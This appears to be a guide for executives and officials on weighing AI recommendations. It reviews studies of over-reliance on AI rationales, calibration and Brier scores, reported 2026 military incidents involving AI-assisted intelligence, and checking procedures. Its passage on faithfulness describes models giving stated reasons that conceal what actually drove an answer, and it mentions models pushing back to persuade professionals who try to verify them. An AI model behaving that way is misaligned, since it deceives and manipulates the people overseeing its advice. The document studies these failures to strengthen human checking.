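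In the experiment, evaluators worked with no AI, with only the AI's recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each person worked in two of these three conditions, assigned at random.

In an early version of the paper, Lane and colleagues reported that evaluators who saw AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When the AI recommended failure, reading its rationale made no difference to how often people followed the advice on objective criteria, but people who read the rationale followed the advice 12 points more often on criteria that called for judgement. The experts were just as susceptible as the other evaluators.

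The effort argument would predict much of this pattern. If the AI says that a proposal lacks a working prototype, the evaluator can look for one in the application, but she has nothing comparable to look up if it says that the idea isn't innovative enough, so the wording has more influence. Records of mouse movements also fit this argument. People who clicked more on the AI's advice about objective failures overrode it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. They may have clicked more because they already doubted the advice, though, so closer reading may not have caused the overrides.

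The versions of the paper differ on the most important result, whether AI advice improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, did better than those who received none, and that the rationale added no further benefit. Léonard Boussioux gives the same account of the benefit in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the latest version concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

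In both versions, evaluators followed the AI's advice more often when they read a rationale, but chose no better than with the recommendation alone. This finding is safer to rely on than the stronger claim, which appeared only when the analysis changed. Wright also reports that evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including when the advice was wrong. The researchers propose that this happened because evaluators stopped checking the advice themselves.

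Mistaken rejections should worry a leader more than the overall score suggests. A company can later drop an option it wrongly kept, but an option rejected early on the AI's advice may never come up again. A chief executive with little time could reasonably spend more of it on the AI's reasons for rejecting options than on its reasons for recommending one.

She can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment. A decision counted as "wrong" if an independent panel of experts disagreed with it, and panels misjudge unusual ideas too. The evaluators were also screening many proposals, while a board may discuss one for a month. The result doesn't justify removing the AI's reasons everywhere, either. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* points out that organisations still have auditors and regulators to satisfy.

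### Tone, agreement and attention

Marusich and colleagues tested the effect of tone in AI explanations with 320 people, who judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. The others also read an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

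Accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups, but people who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who read none. The extremely persuasive style had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing, and it also made people slower to decide. A further analysis, which Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned in advance, suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Plain prose is apparently enough to make people follow an AI more often, so asking for a sober tone won't protect a leader from this effect. These participants also learned after every judgement whether they had been right, which a leader rarely finds out at all.

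Another idea is to split the advice by type of evidence, so that the reader can see whether the different types support the same conclusion. Mishra and colleagues tried this with 240 people who had some experience of buying used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each listing and was right for 75% of them. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the car's specifications. Others saw written explanations, both aids, or neither.

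| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| No separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations improved people's decisions by about three points. People who saw them overrode wrong advice less often, a difference small enough to be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that explanations helped people spot errors. Separate verdicts raised reliance on right advice by about the same amount but led people to miss more errors than explanations did.

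Whether either aid is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 recommendations at this level of AI accuracy, explanations prevent about 3.5 rejections of good advice but lead reviewers to accept about 0.6 more errors. They do harm overall only if accepting an error is at least six times as bad as rejecting good advice. The separate verdicts prevent 3.7 rejections but lead reviewers to accept 1.5 more errors, so they do harm overall once accepting an error is about 2.4 times as bad. A chief executive reviewing a pricing decision might accept either aid, but few commanders would accept the separate verdicts when the AI is identifying targets.

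Even with both aids, participants were right only 66.9% of the time, when accepting every AI verdict would have made them right 75% of the time. The aids helped because they led people to follow the AI more often, and the AI was more accurate than they were. If a leader's own judgment on a question is better than the AI's, following it more often would make her decisions worse.

The extra reliance came from listings where the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. When participants could see this agreement, they followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. Seeing the verdicts disagree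 might have made participants more cautious, but it had no effect on their decisions.

Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. A commander faces this problem when he reads in a briefing that satellite images and intercepted messages both indicate an attack. If one model interpreted both, the two signs are not fully independent. He should ask who or what interpreted each source, and whether an analyst who saw only one of them reached the same conclusion.

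Explanations can also change where people look. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, wear eye-tracking glasses while they considered an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. The staff judged six suggestions with a short explanation under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With explanations, the typical share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. The staff accepted almost the same number of suggestions either way and felt equally confident.

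Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But staff may have checked the plan too little, since that is where a bad suggestion would show up. The study can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it measured how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they were right to accept them. Still, the participants were professionals doing their own kind of work, and a three-word reason was enough to shift their gaze from the plan to the explanation.

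Doctors may also be susceptible to the effect. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did more harm than good.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the chief executive checks the rationale for leaving Poland and finds that larger rivals are not taking most of the growth. This error doesn't necessarily undermine the recommendation, because the claim about rivals may have played no part in producing it. Even if every claim in the rationale is true, the recommendation may still come from something the rationale doesn't mention.

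People also give reasons that don't explain how they reached an answer. In Communications of the ACM, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gives the example of recognising a cat. When asked how they knew it was a cat, people mention the pointed ears and the tail, but that doesn't explain how they recognised it. An AI that generates its explanation separately from its answer can likewise give whatever explanation sounds plausible. Palod and colleagues suspect that training models to please users adds to the problem, because a satisfying explanation makes readers feel that they understand.

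Careful reading will not reliably expose an unfaithful reason. Palod and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw a single answer trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the question or the reasoning trace and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change together. For example, they might add a hint to the question that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B and its reasons never mention the expert, those reasons are unfaithful. If researchers shorten or alter a reasoning trace partway through and the model still reaches the same answer, the removed or altered steps probably weren't needed for it.

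A company can run a simple version of the hint test with an ordinary chatbot. In the invented test on the Polish business, the AI's recommendation usually followed whichever way the request said the board was leaning. Staff who kept those answers can check whether the rationales mention the board's opinion. If they discuss only losses, leases and rivals, they omit the factor that decided most of the runs. Staff can also remove a fact that the rationale calls decisive and ask again. If the AI still recommends closing the business just as firmly but gives a new decisive reason, the original reason probably had little effect on the recommendation.

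A test of this kind can show that a reason is unfaithful, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the reason is faithful, because staff can only test for influences they have thought of. Published results give no grounds for assuming that traces are faithful. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models did not always follow their own traces, and others, several by the same research group, in which models could reach a correct answer even when the trace didn't make sense. Users of the leading commercial models have a further problem, because the summary they see can misrepresent even a faithful trace.

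### What each kind of reason does to trust

Palod and colleagues compared several of these forms directly. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each one eight AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like a minister reading advice on epidemics.

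The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are public. Each group of 25 people saw the answers in a different form: alone, with the full trace, with a summary of the trace, with an argument that the answer was correct, or with arguments both for and against it. False trust, in the last column of the table, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
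|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, as rationales did in the other experiments. People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and still accepted more right ones than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

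Their figures don't fully support that claim. Summaries also did better than no explanation on both kinds of answer, and false trust was highest among people who saw the answer alone. The forms can be compared by dividing the share of right answers people accepted by the share of wrong answers they accepted. A ratio of 1 would mean that people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate. The ratio is 1.11 for the answer alone, 1.28 for the one-sided argument, 1.29 for the summary, 1.39 for the full trace and 1.44 for both sides. All the explanations seem to have informed people a little, and the two-sided one most. But with only about 100 wrong answers per group, chance could easily produce a gap of seven points, so even the advantage of the two-sided explanation is tentative.

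The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. After each answer, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning trace 57% of the time. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument afterwards to justify an answer it hadn't produced, so the argument couldn't have been a record of how the AI reached that answer.

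People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. Palod and colleagues caution that most of the answers in the second case happened to be wrong, so distrusting them for any reason would have improved accuracy.

People's prior knowledge also mattered. Those who said they knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly when they saw no explanation, and no form of explanation beat that. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time were right 47% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with arguments for and against it. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense. A finance director probably doesn't need the AI's reasons to judge a claim about cash flow, and might do better to ignore them. For a claim about Polish employment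 law, she would want to read the arguments for and against it.

### Telling persuasion from information

A reader can check much of a rationale by asking what would show each sentence to be false. Here is how a reader might do this for the rationale on Poland.

| Statement | What the chief executive finds |
|---|---|
| Closing is the soundest course. | This is the recommendation again. |
| The business has lost money for three years. | True, but the accounts also show seven profitable years before that. |
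| Larger rivals are taking most of the market's growth. | Nothing in the file supports this. |
| Leaving now would free capital for stronger markets. | Selling would do the same, and the AI names no stronger market. |

Only the statement about the losses was both relevant and supported, and it left out the better years. The claim about rivals could settle the decision, so staff should look for sales figures before anyone relies on it. A rationale made up mostly of sentences like the first and the last serves more to persuade than to inform, even if it sounds reasonable.

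An AI rationale in which every criterion favours the same option is another warning sign. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators aligned with the AI when its rationale was persuasive and its verdicts on the criteria all favoured the same conclusion. But serious options in a hard decision nearly always have something in their favour. If the AI's paper rates closing best on cost, speed, risk, staff morale and reputation, the model has probably fitted its assessments to the conclusion, or the company has given it a one-sided file.

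The most revealing check is for the chief executive to open a new session, attach the same documents and ask for the strongest case for selling, which takes two minutes. If the result convinces her as much as the case for closing did, she can't use the quality of the writing to judge which option is better, and she can keep only the facts she has confirmed from both texts. If the case for selling is weak, and she can verify its weak points, she has some evidence against selling. A weak case isn't enough by itself, because a model that favours closing might deliberately argue badly for selling.

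Pressing the original AI about its reasons is less reliable. When professionals try to validate a model's output, the model may push back and try to persuade them, which the D^3 Institute at Harvard calls "persuasion bombing." If a challenge produces longer and more emphatic text but no new facts, the recommendation becomes harder to resist but no more likely to be right.

The order of reading also matters. A ward manager who reads the shift plan before the AI's reasons has already looked at the evidence that the reasons might distract her from, and a chief executive can do the same with the accounts. Either of them can also ask for just the recommendation and a list of the facts it depends on, which gives them the part they can check without the connecting argument that makes people comply. If the person who must answer for the decision reads the reasons last, after forming her own argument,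 it is harder for her to use the AI's as an excuse.

During a flood there may be no time for any of this. The mayor can still ask for one sentence on why the AI recommends its plan over the one the city has rehearsed, and have somebody check the fact that sentence depends on. If the reason is that the harbour bridge is closed, a phone call will show whether that's true. An answer with no fact anyone could check gives her no new reason to abandon the rehearsed plan.

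## Checking the facts and the stated confidence

A well-argued recommendation can still rest on a false claim. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed an example from the US war with Iran in spring 2026. An intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military started planning to intercept it. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, and that it was wrong about the cargo.

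### What is known about the ship

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts what CNN's sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence, public information and details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report. The report looked like any other, and officials treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

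All of this comes from anonymous sources. Four said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, but according to Hindustan Times, only two gave the most dramatic details, that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that supplied the underlying intelligence didn't respond to CNN.

Many details a reviewer would want are missing. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials discovered the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is also unclear which checks the report had passed, and whether the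 analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence. The right remedy depends on these details. If the chatbot invented the finding, the military needs a better model or a rule against using chatbots for this work. If the manifest was ambiguous and the analyst pushed the chatbot towards an alarming reading, a better model might have made the same mistake.

A reader who searches for the story soon finds half a dozen articles, including Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they are all based on CNN's report and its four sources. Details also changed as outlets copied them. In The Indian Express, one source called the report "entirely false" and another said that it "almost started a war", while Hindustan Times attributed both statements to a single source. TechRadar's headline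 changed the components of a weapons programme to "nuclear arms on board". An AI system that listed the six articles as support for a claim would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may well be true of the analyst, but it is less convincing for the officials who prepared the boarding, because they apparently learned only at the end that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a familiar type of document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

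Nobody outside the government can tell how common such reports are. One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's own AI platform in its first five months. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking what AI tools produce.

### The school in Minab

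On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

The evidence that the military's information was out of date is fairly strong. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes satellite images from years before the attack that showed walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary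 Guard.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps planners choose and rank targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. They also blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to the units that protect civilians, which never reviewed the site. In March, the sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had held people responsible. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

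These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the AI systems used in the war largely did what their programmers intended. A system can work as intended and still pass on a seven-year-old mistake, faster and to more people than before. It is still uncertain whether the software made anyone less likely to check. The investigation might answer that, but in October Pentagon officials were planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

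It is also unclear whether commanders saw a warning, which matters for preventing a repetition. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, CNN reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. Connecting the systems would help a great deal if the only problem was a note in an unconnected system, but better software can't be the whole answer if somebody saw a warning and carried on. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, says there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

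The military has since changed the software. According to Keating, Palantir has made upgrades meant to have Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. The Russian news site 72news, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to the system, new public data on where civilians are, and AI checks of what a building is used for. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* adds that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures.

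The new data is probably the more valuable part, because an AI that rechecks the same stale record will mostly give the same answer, whereas a recent public map could contradict the record. Some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab is still high, according to 72news.

### What a provenance display has to show

Both cases suggest what a leader needs to see beside an important claim. Suppose an AI system advises the mayor to evacuate the coastal district by 18:00 because the harbour bridge will be under water by midnight. A provenance display for the claim about the bridge might look like this invented example.

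| Item | Entry for "the bridge will be under water by midnight" |
|---|---|
| Source | Engineer's survey of the bridge; weather service forecast |
| Date | Survey made in June 2019 and entered in March 2026; forecast issued at 14:00 today |
| Independence | Two news reports in the file repeat the same forecast |
| Inferred by the model | The time "midnight", which appears in neither source |
| Missing | Water gauge readings since 11:00; any record of work on the bridge since 2019 |

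The source entry should lead to the original passage, because a language model can cite a document that doesn't exist or a real one that doesn't support the claim. For the same reason, the software should copy sources and dates from its own records of what it retrieved. If the model writes these details itself, somebody has to check them too.

Each fact needs both the date it entered the database and the date someone last confirmed it firsthand. The bridge survey entered the database in March 2026, so it looks recent, but the engineer last visited the bridge in 2019. In Minab, showing when someone had last confirmed the building's use might have prompted a question.

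Repeated evidence adds much less than independent evidence. Suppose the mayor thinks there is a 20% chance that the sea wall is leaking. She then receives a report that would be three times as likely if the wall were leaking as if it weren't, which should raise her estimate to 43%. A second report of the same quality, from someone who inspected the wall separately, should raise it to 69%. But if the second report only repeats the first, her estimate should stay at 43%. If a summary mentions only "multiple reports", she can't tell whether they are independent.

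The Chinese ship report most obviously lacked the line on inference. The manifest was evidence, and the claim that the cargo was for nuclear weapons was a conclusion that a chatbot drew from it. Once the analyst put that conclusion into a standard report, readers couldn't tell the two apart. The label has to stay with the claim each time someone copies it into another document, so that the person making the decision still sees it.

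Missing information is the hardest item to display, since no system can list all the information it lacks. People can work around this by deciding in advance which facts a type of decision requires and having the display show a blank for each one that is missing. For an air strike, the list might include the date of the latest image, who uses the building now and whether a civilian protection team has reviewed the site. For Minab, the entry for the civilian protection review would have been blank.

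A neat table with every box filled in can also mislead, since it looks like proof that somebody has verified the contents but only shows the reader where to look. Such a display works best if it covers only a few claims, because a duty officer won't read provenance for 60 sentences.

### Checking the facts on which the choice turns

Only two or three of the facts in an AI paper need checking, because the choice would stay the same if the others were wrong. The following procedure finds those two or three.

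1. List the factual claims on which the recommendation depends, including any that it takes for granted.
2. For each one, suppose that it is false and ask whether the choice would change. Drop the claims for which it wouldn't.
3. From the rest, choose the two or three that are most likely to be wrong.
4. Open the original source at the relevant passage. A summary by the same model doesn't count.
5. Find out when a person or instrument last observed the fact, and what could have changed since.
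6. Confirm it by a route that avoids both the model and the record it used, such as a call to someone on the spot.
7. Mark the claim as confirmed, false or unconfirmed, and decide before checking what will happen if it stays unconfirmed.

For the company that may close its business in Poland, the first three steps could produce this table. The figures and facts are again invented.

| Claim | Would the choice change if it were false? | How likely is it to be wrong? | Quickest check |
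|---|---|---|---|
| The business has lost money for three years | Probably not | Very unlikely | Already in the accounts |
| The main leases end in March | Yes | Unlikely | Read the leases |
| Renewing means ten more years | Yes | Quite possible | Call the landlord |
| Nobody wants to buy the business | Yes | Likely | Ask the finance director |

The AI's paper might spend most of its length on the losses, which are the least useful thing to check. The claim about buyers deserves the most attention, because the model inferred it only from the absence of an offer in the file. The landlord might also accept a two-year extension that the file doesn't mention. Two phone calls, one about buyers and one to the landlord, could therefore overturn a recommendation that the file appears to support well.

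The last step in the procedure is to decide what to do with an unconfirmed claim, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. If nobody can confirm what a foreign ship is carrying, the commander should normally wait, as long as he can keep following it. If nobody can confirm that the harbour bridge will stay open, the mayor should probably evacuate early. Leaders who decide this only after the check has failed are likely to do whatever they already wanted.

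Someone other than the person who consulted the AI should do the checks. Research at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). The analyst who wrote the report on the ship may have been the least likely to doubt it.

The obstacle to these checks often seems to be a shortage of people assigned to the job, though the usual objection is that there is no time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If checking a building's present use took ten minutes, 1,000 checks would take 167 hours of work, or seven people working around the clock for a day. Real checks might take far longer, and some targets would need several. The cuts to the civilian protection units also suggest a shortage of staff.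 Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

### Evidence, verdicts and doubts

An AI system can help people check its verdict by showing the source evidence, giving reasons for the verdict, or explaining why it is uncertain, for instance because two sources contradict each other. *Show Me the Evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2026) examined these aids in AI-supported fact-checking. People without special expertise judged whether claims were true and whether an AI system's verdicts on them were right. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether its advice was correct. In every condition, participants could easily open the underlying evidence.

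They relied on that evidence throughout, whichever explanation they received. When the system gave a written explanation, they consulted the evidence less often but returned to it if the explanation seemed weak or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable each source was, although the researchers had removed the sources' names.

This supports making the evidence easy to reach, and it suggests that readers want the source line even when nobody offers it. More worrying for a leader, participants went to the evidence when an explanation looked flawed, which is sensible but doesn't protect against a wrong explanation that looks fine. The ward managers who looked less at the shift plan once the AI gave its reasons may also have relied on the explanation instead of checking. It seems safer to choose which facts to check by how much depends on them than by how doubtful the explanation sounds.

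The participants also checked short claims on which someone had already collected evidence, an advantage that leaders often lack. A minister who asks whether a rival state will back down cannot look up the answer. The results apply best to the concrete facts within a recommendation, such as what a building is used for or when a lease ends.

### Ways of stating confidence

Some claims can't be confirmed in time, or at all, so the leader has to consider the system's stated confidence, which can be a number, a range or a description in words.

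A number, such as "90% likely", is the only one of the three that allows exact comparison and scoring, but it looks precise however it was produced. A language model can write "90%" as it writes any other text. Developers can also calculate a figure from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, or run the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. These methods can give different numbers for the same claim. None of them detects an error in the file, since a model can answer "military site" every time if that is what the database contains.

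Words such as "likely" are easier to read and avoid false precision, but people understand them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, recalled that his team had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". They had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. US intelligence agencies' analytic standards now give such terms numerical ranges, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". A chatbot doesn't follow that scale unless told to, and the reader can't tell whether it did.

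A range is a good way to state an uncertain quantity. The mayor learns much more from "The water will reach between 2.1 and 3.4 metres, with 80% confidence" than from "about 2.7 metres", particularly if the sea wall is three metres high. But models can make their ranges too narrow, as GPT-4o did in the stock forecasts, and a range means very little without a stated confidence level.

Whatever the format, the reader needs to know which claim a stated confidence applies to. Suppose a plan works only if three independent facts are all true, and the AI is rightly 90% sure of each. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so a summary that gives the plan "90% confidence" overstates the plan's chance of working.

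When an event is rare, most warnings of it can be false. Imagine that one ship in 1,000 carries weapons components, and that a system flags 99% of those ships but also 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 ships, it would flag 99 that carry components and 999 that don't. A flagged ship would therefore have about a 9% chance of carrying them, even though the system is right about 99% of ships. Alarming claims about rare events need separate confirmation, however good the system's general record is.

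### Measuring calibration

If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. To measure calibration, researchers collect many claims already known to be true or false, group them by the system's stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with the share that were true.

The *Brier score* turns the same comparison into a single number. For each claim, let *p* be the stated probability and *o* the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The score is the average of the squared differences:

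Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a system that answers 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Suppose a system makes 20 claims at 90% confidence and 14 are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.00, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.25. The system was right more often than not, but because it was overconfident, it scored no better than one that always answers 50%.

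If it had made the same 20 claims at 70% confidence, each true claim would have added 0.09 and each false one 0.49, for a total of 4.20 and a score of 0.21. The claims are the same, so the whole improvement comes from more accurate confidence.

A system that gives 70% to every claim can be well calibrated, but it doesn't help the leader tell which six are false. A third system might give 90% to ten of the claims, nine of which are true, and 50% to the other ten, five of which are true.

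| Stated confidence | True claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten, 50% for ten | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.17 |

The last system is as well calibrated as the second, but it is more useful because it shows which claims most need checking. Researchers call this ability to separate true claims from false ones *discrimination*. A leader who asks a supplier about calibration should also ask about discrimination, since a system can be perfectly calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

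### Why a crisis rarely has a track record

These scores need a fair number of comparable claims with known outcomes. Twenty can be enough to reveal gross overconfidence. If a system's 90% claims were true 90% of the time, it would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 90 attempts. Five claims are nearly useless for this test, because even a perfectly calibrated system would get at least one wrong 41% of the time.

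Crises are too rare to provide enough cases for an AI system's track record, so reviewers have to include other kinds of cases, and it is debatable which ones are similar enough. A system that predicts shipping delays well may be useless for predicting whether a navy will shoot. Developers also replace their models every few months, so most of the record would come from models no longer in use. Some claims can never be checked at all. If a company leaves a market, for example, no one finds out how it would have done by staying.

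The best substitute is to score smaller claims. An agency can't build a record on "evacuation is the right choice", but in a single flood season it can collect hundreds of statements about water levels, road closures and arrival times, and check them within days. A company can do the same with forecasts of monthly sales or delivery dates. These checks show whether the factual claims behind the system's advice are right about 90% of the time when it gives them 90% confidence. They reveal little about how well the system combines those facts into advice, and a good score in an ordinary season may not hold in an extraordinary storm, when the mayor most needs the system to be reliable.

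If there is no relevant record of how the AI's confidence figures compared with outcomes, the display should make that clear. The leader should then give the figure about as much weight as an unknown adviser's "I'm quite sure".

### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

Even a well-calibrated model doesn't help if readers misjudge how confident it is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

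People overestimated how often the model was right. The model's internal confidence also distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than people did, so it contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the model's normal explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues then reduced both problems by rewording the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. A leader usually can't see those internal probabilities, but the company or ministry that buys the system can ask for wording that reflects them and test whether it does. Staff can also limit the length of explanations, which removes one false signal of accuracy.

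The experiment used quiz questions and older models. Newer models may express doubt better, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the effect of length, because it comes from the reader. A 30-page strategy paper could plausibly have the same effect. Conversation can have a similar influence. Washington Technology cites a Princeton paper in which talking to a popular chatbot in its normal setting made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. An executive who feels more confident after an hour with a chatbot should ask which new fact justifies the change.

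Explanations can also make users better calibrated without making them more accurate, as they reportedly did in a 2026 study of physicians. The table of Brier scores shows how this can happen, since all three systems were right 14 times and differed only in how well their confidence matched the truth. Better calibration may be worth little to a doctor who must choose a treatment at once, but it is worth more to someone who can act on the doubt. A chief executive who knows that her judgment on the Polish leases is close to a guess can call the landlord before signing, and a mayor who is only 60% sure about the bridge can send buses to both sides of the harbour.

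## Comparing options across scenarios

Some facts stay uncertain even after staff check them carefully, so the leader has to choose without knowing which situation she is in. She can still find out how much the uncertainty matters by working out how each option would turn out in each possible situation.

Suppose a hospital network discovers ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The director doesn't know whether the attack is contained at a few sites or already widespread. An AI system puts the chance of a widespread attack at 40%, estimates the losses shown below (in millions of dollars), and recommends shutting everything down. All the figures are invented.

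| Option | Loss if contained | Loss if widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Shut everything down | 20 | 24 |
| Isolate the affected sites | 8 | 60 |

### Options, futures and counterfactuals

The rows are the options the director can choose between, and the columns are possible futures, which she can't choose. A staff paper that describes "a shutdown scenario" and "an isolation scenario" has confused options with futures, often by pairing each option with the future that suits it. If the paper discusses shutdown only for a widespread attack and isolation only for a contained one, isolation seems to cause a third of the loss (8 against 24), and readers don't see that its loss in a widespread attack would be 60.

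A counterfactual describes the AI system, so it belongs in neither the rows nor the columns. For example, a very cautious system might recommend isolation only if it estimated the chance of a widespread attack at below 10%, although the losses in the table favour isolation for any chance up to 25%.

### What the recommendation alone leaves out

The AI's recommendation follows from expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability. Shutdown has an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 24 = 21.6, and isolation 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 60 = 28.8. If *p* is the chance that the attack is widespread, the expected loss is 20 + 4*p* for shutdown and 8 + 52*p* for isolation. The two are equal when *p* is 25%, which is the switch point.

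The director therefore only needs to judge whether the true chance could be below a quarter, not whether 40% is exactly right. She can test the losses in the same way. The figure of 60 is probably the least certain in the table, but it would have to fall below 42 before isolation became the better choice.

Now suppose her staff propose a partial shutdown that keeps only emergency and intensive care connected. It would cost 12 if the attack is contained and 32 if it is widespread.

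| Option | Expected loss at 40% | Best when the chance of a widespread attack is | Worst loss | Maximum regret |
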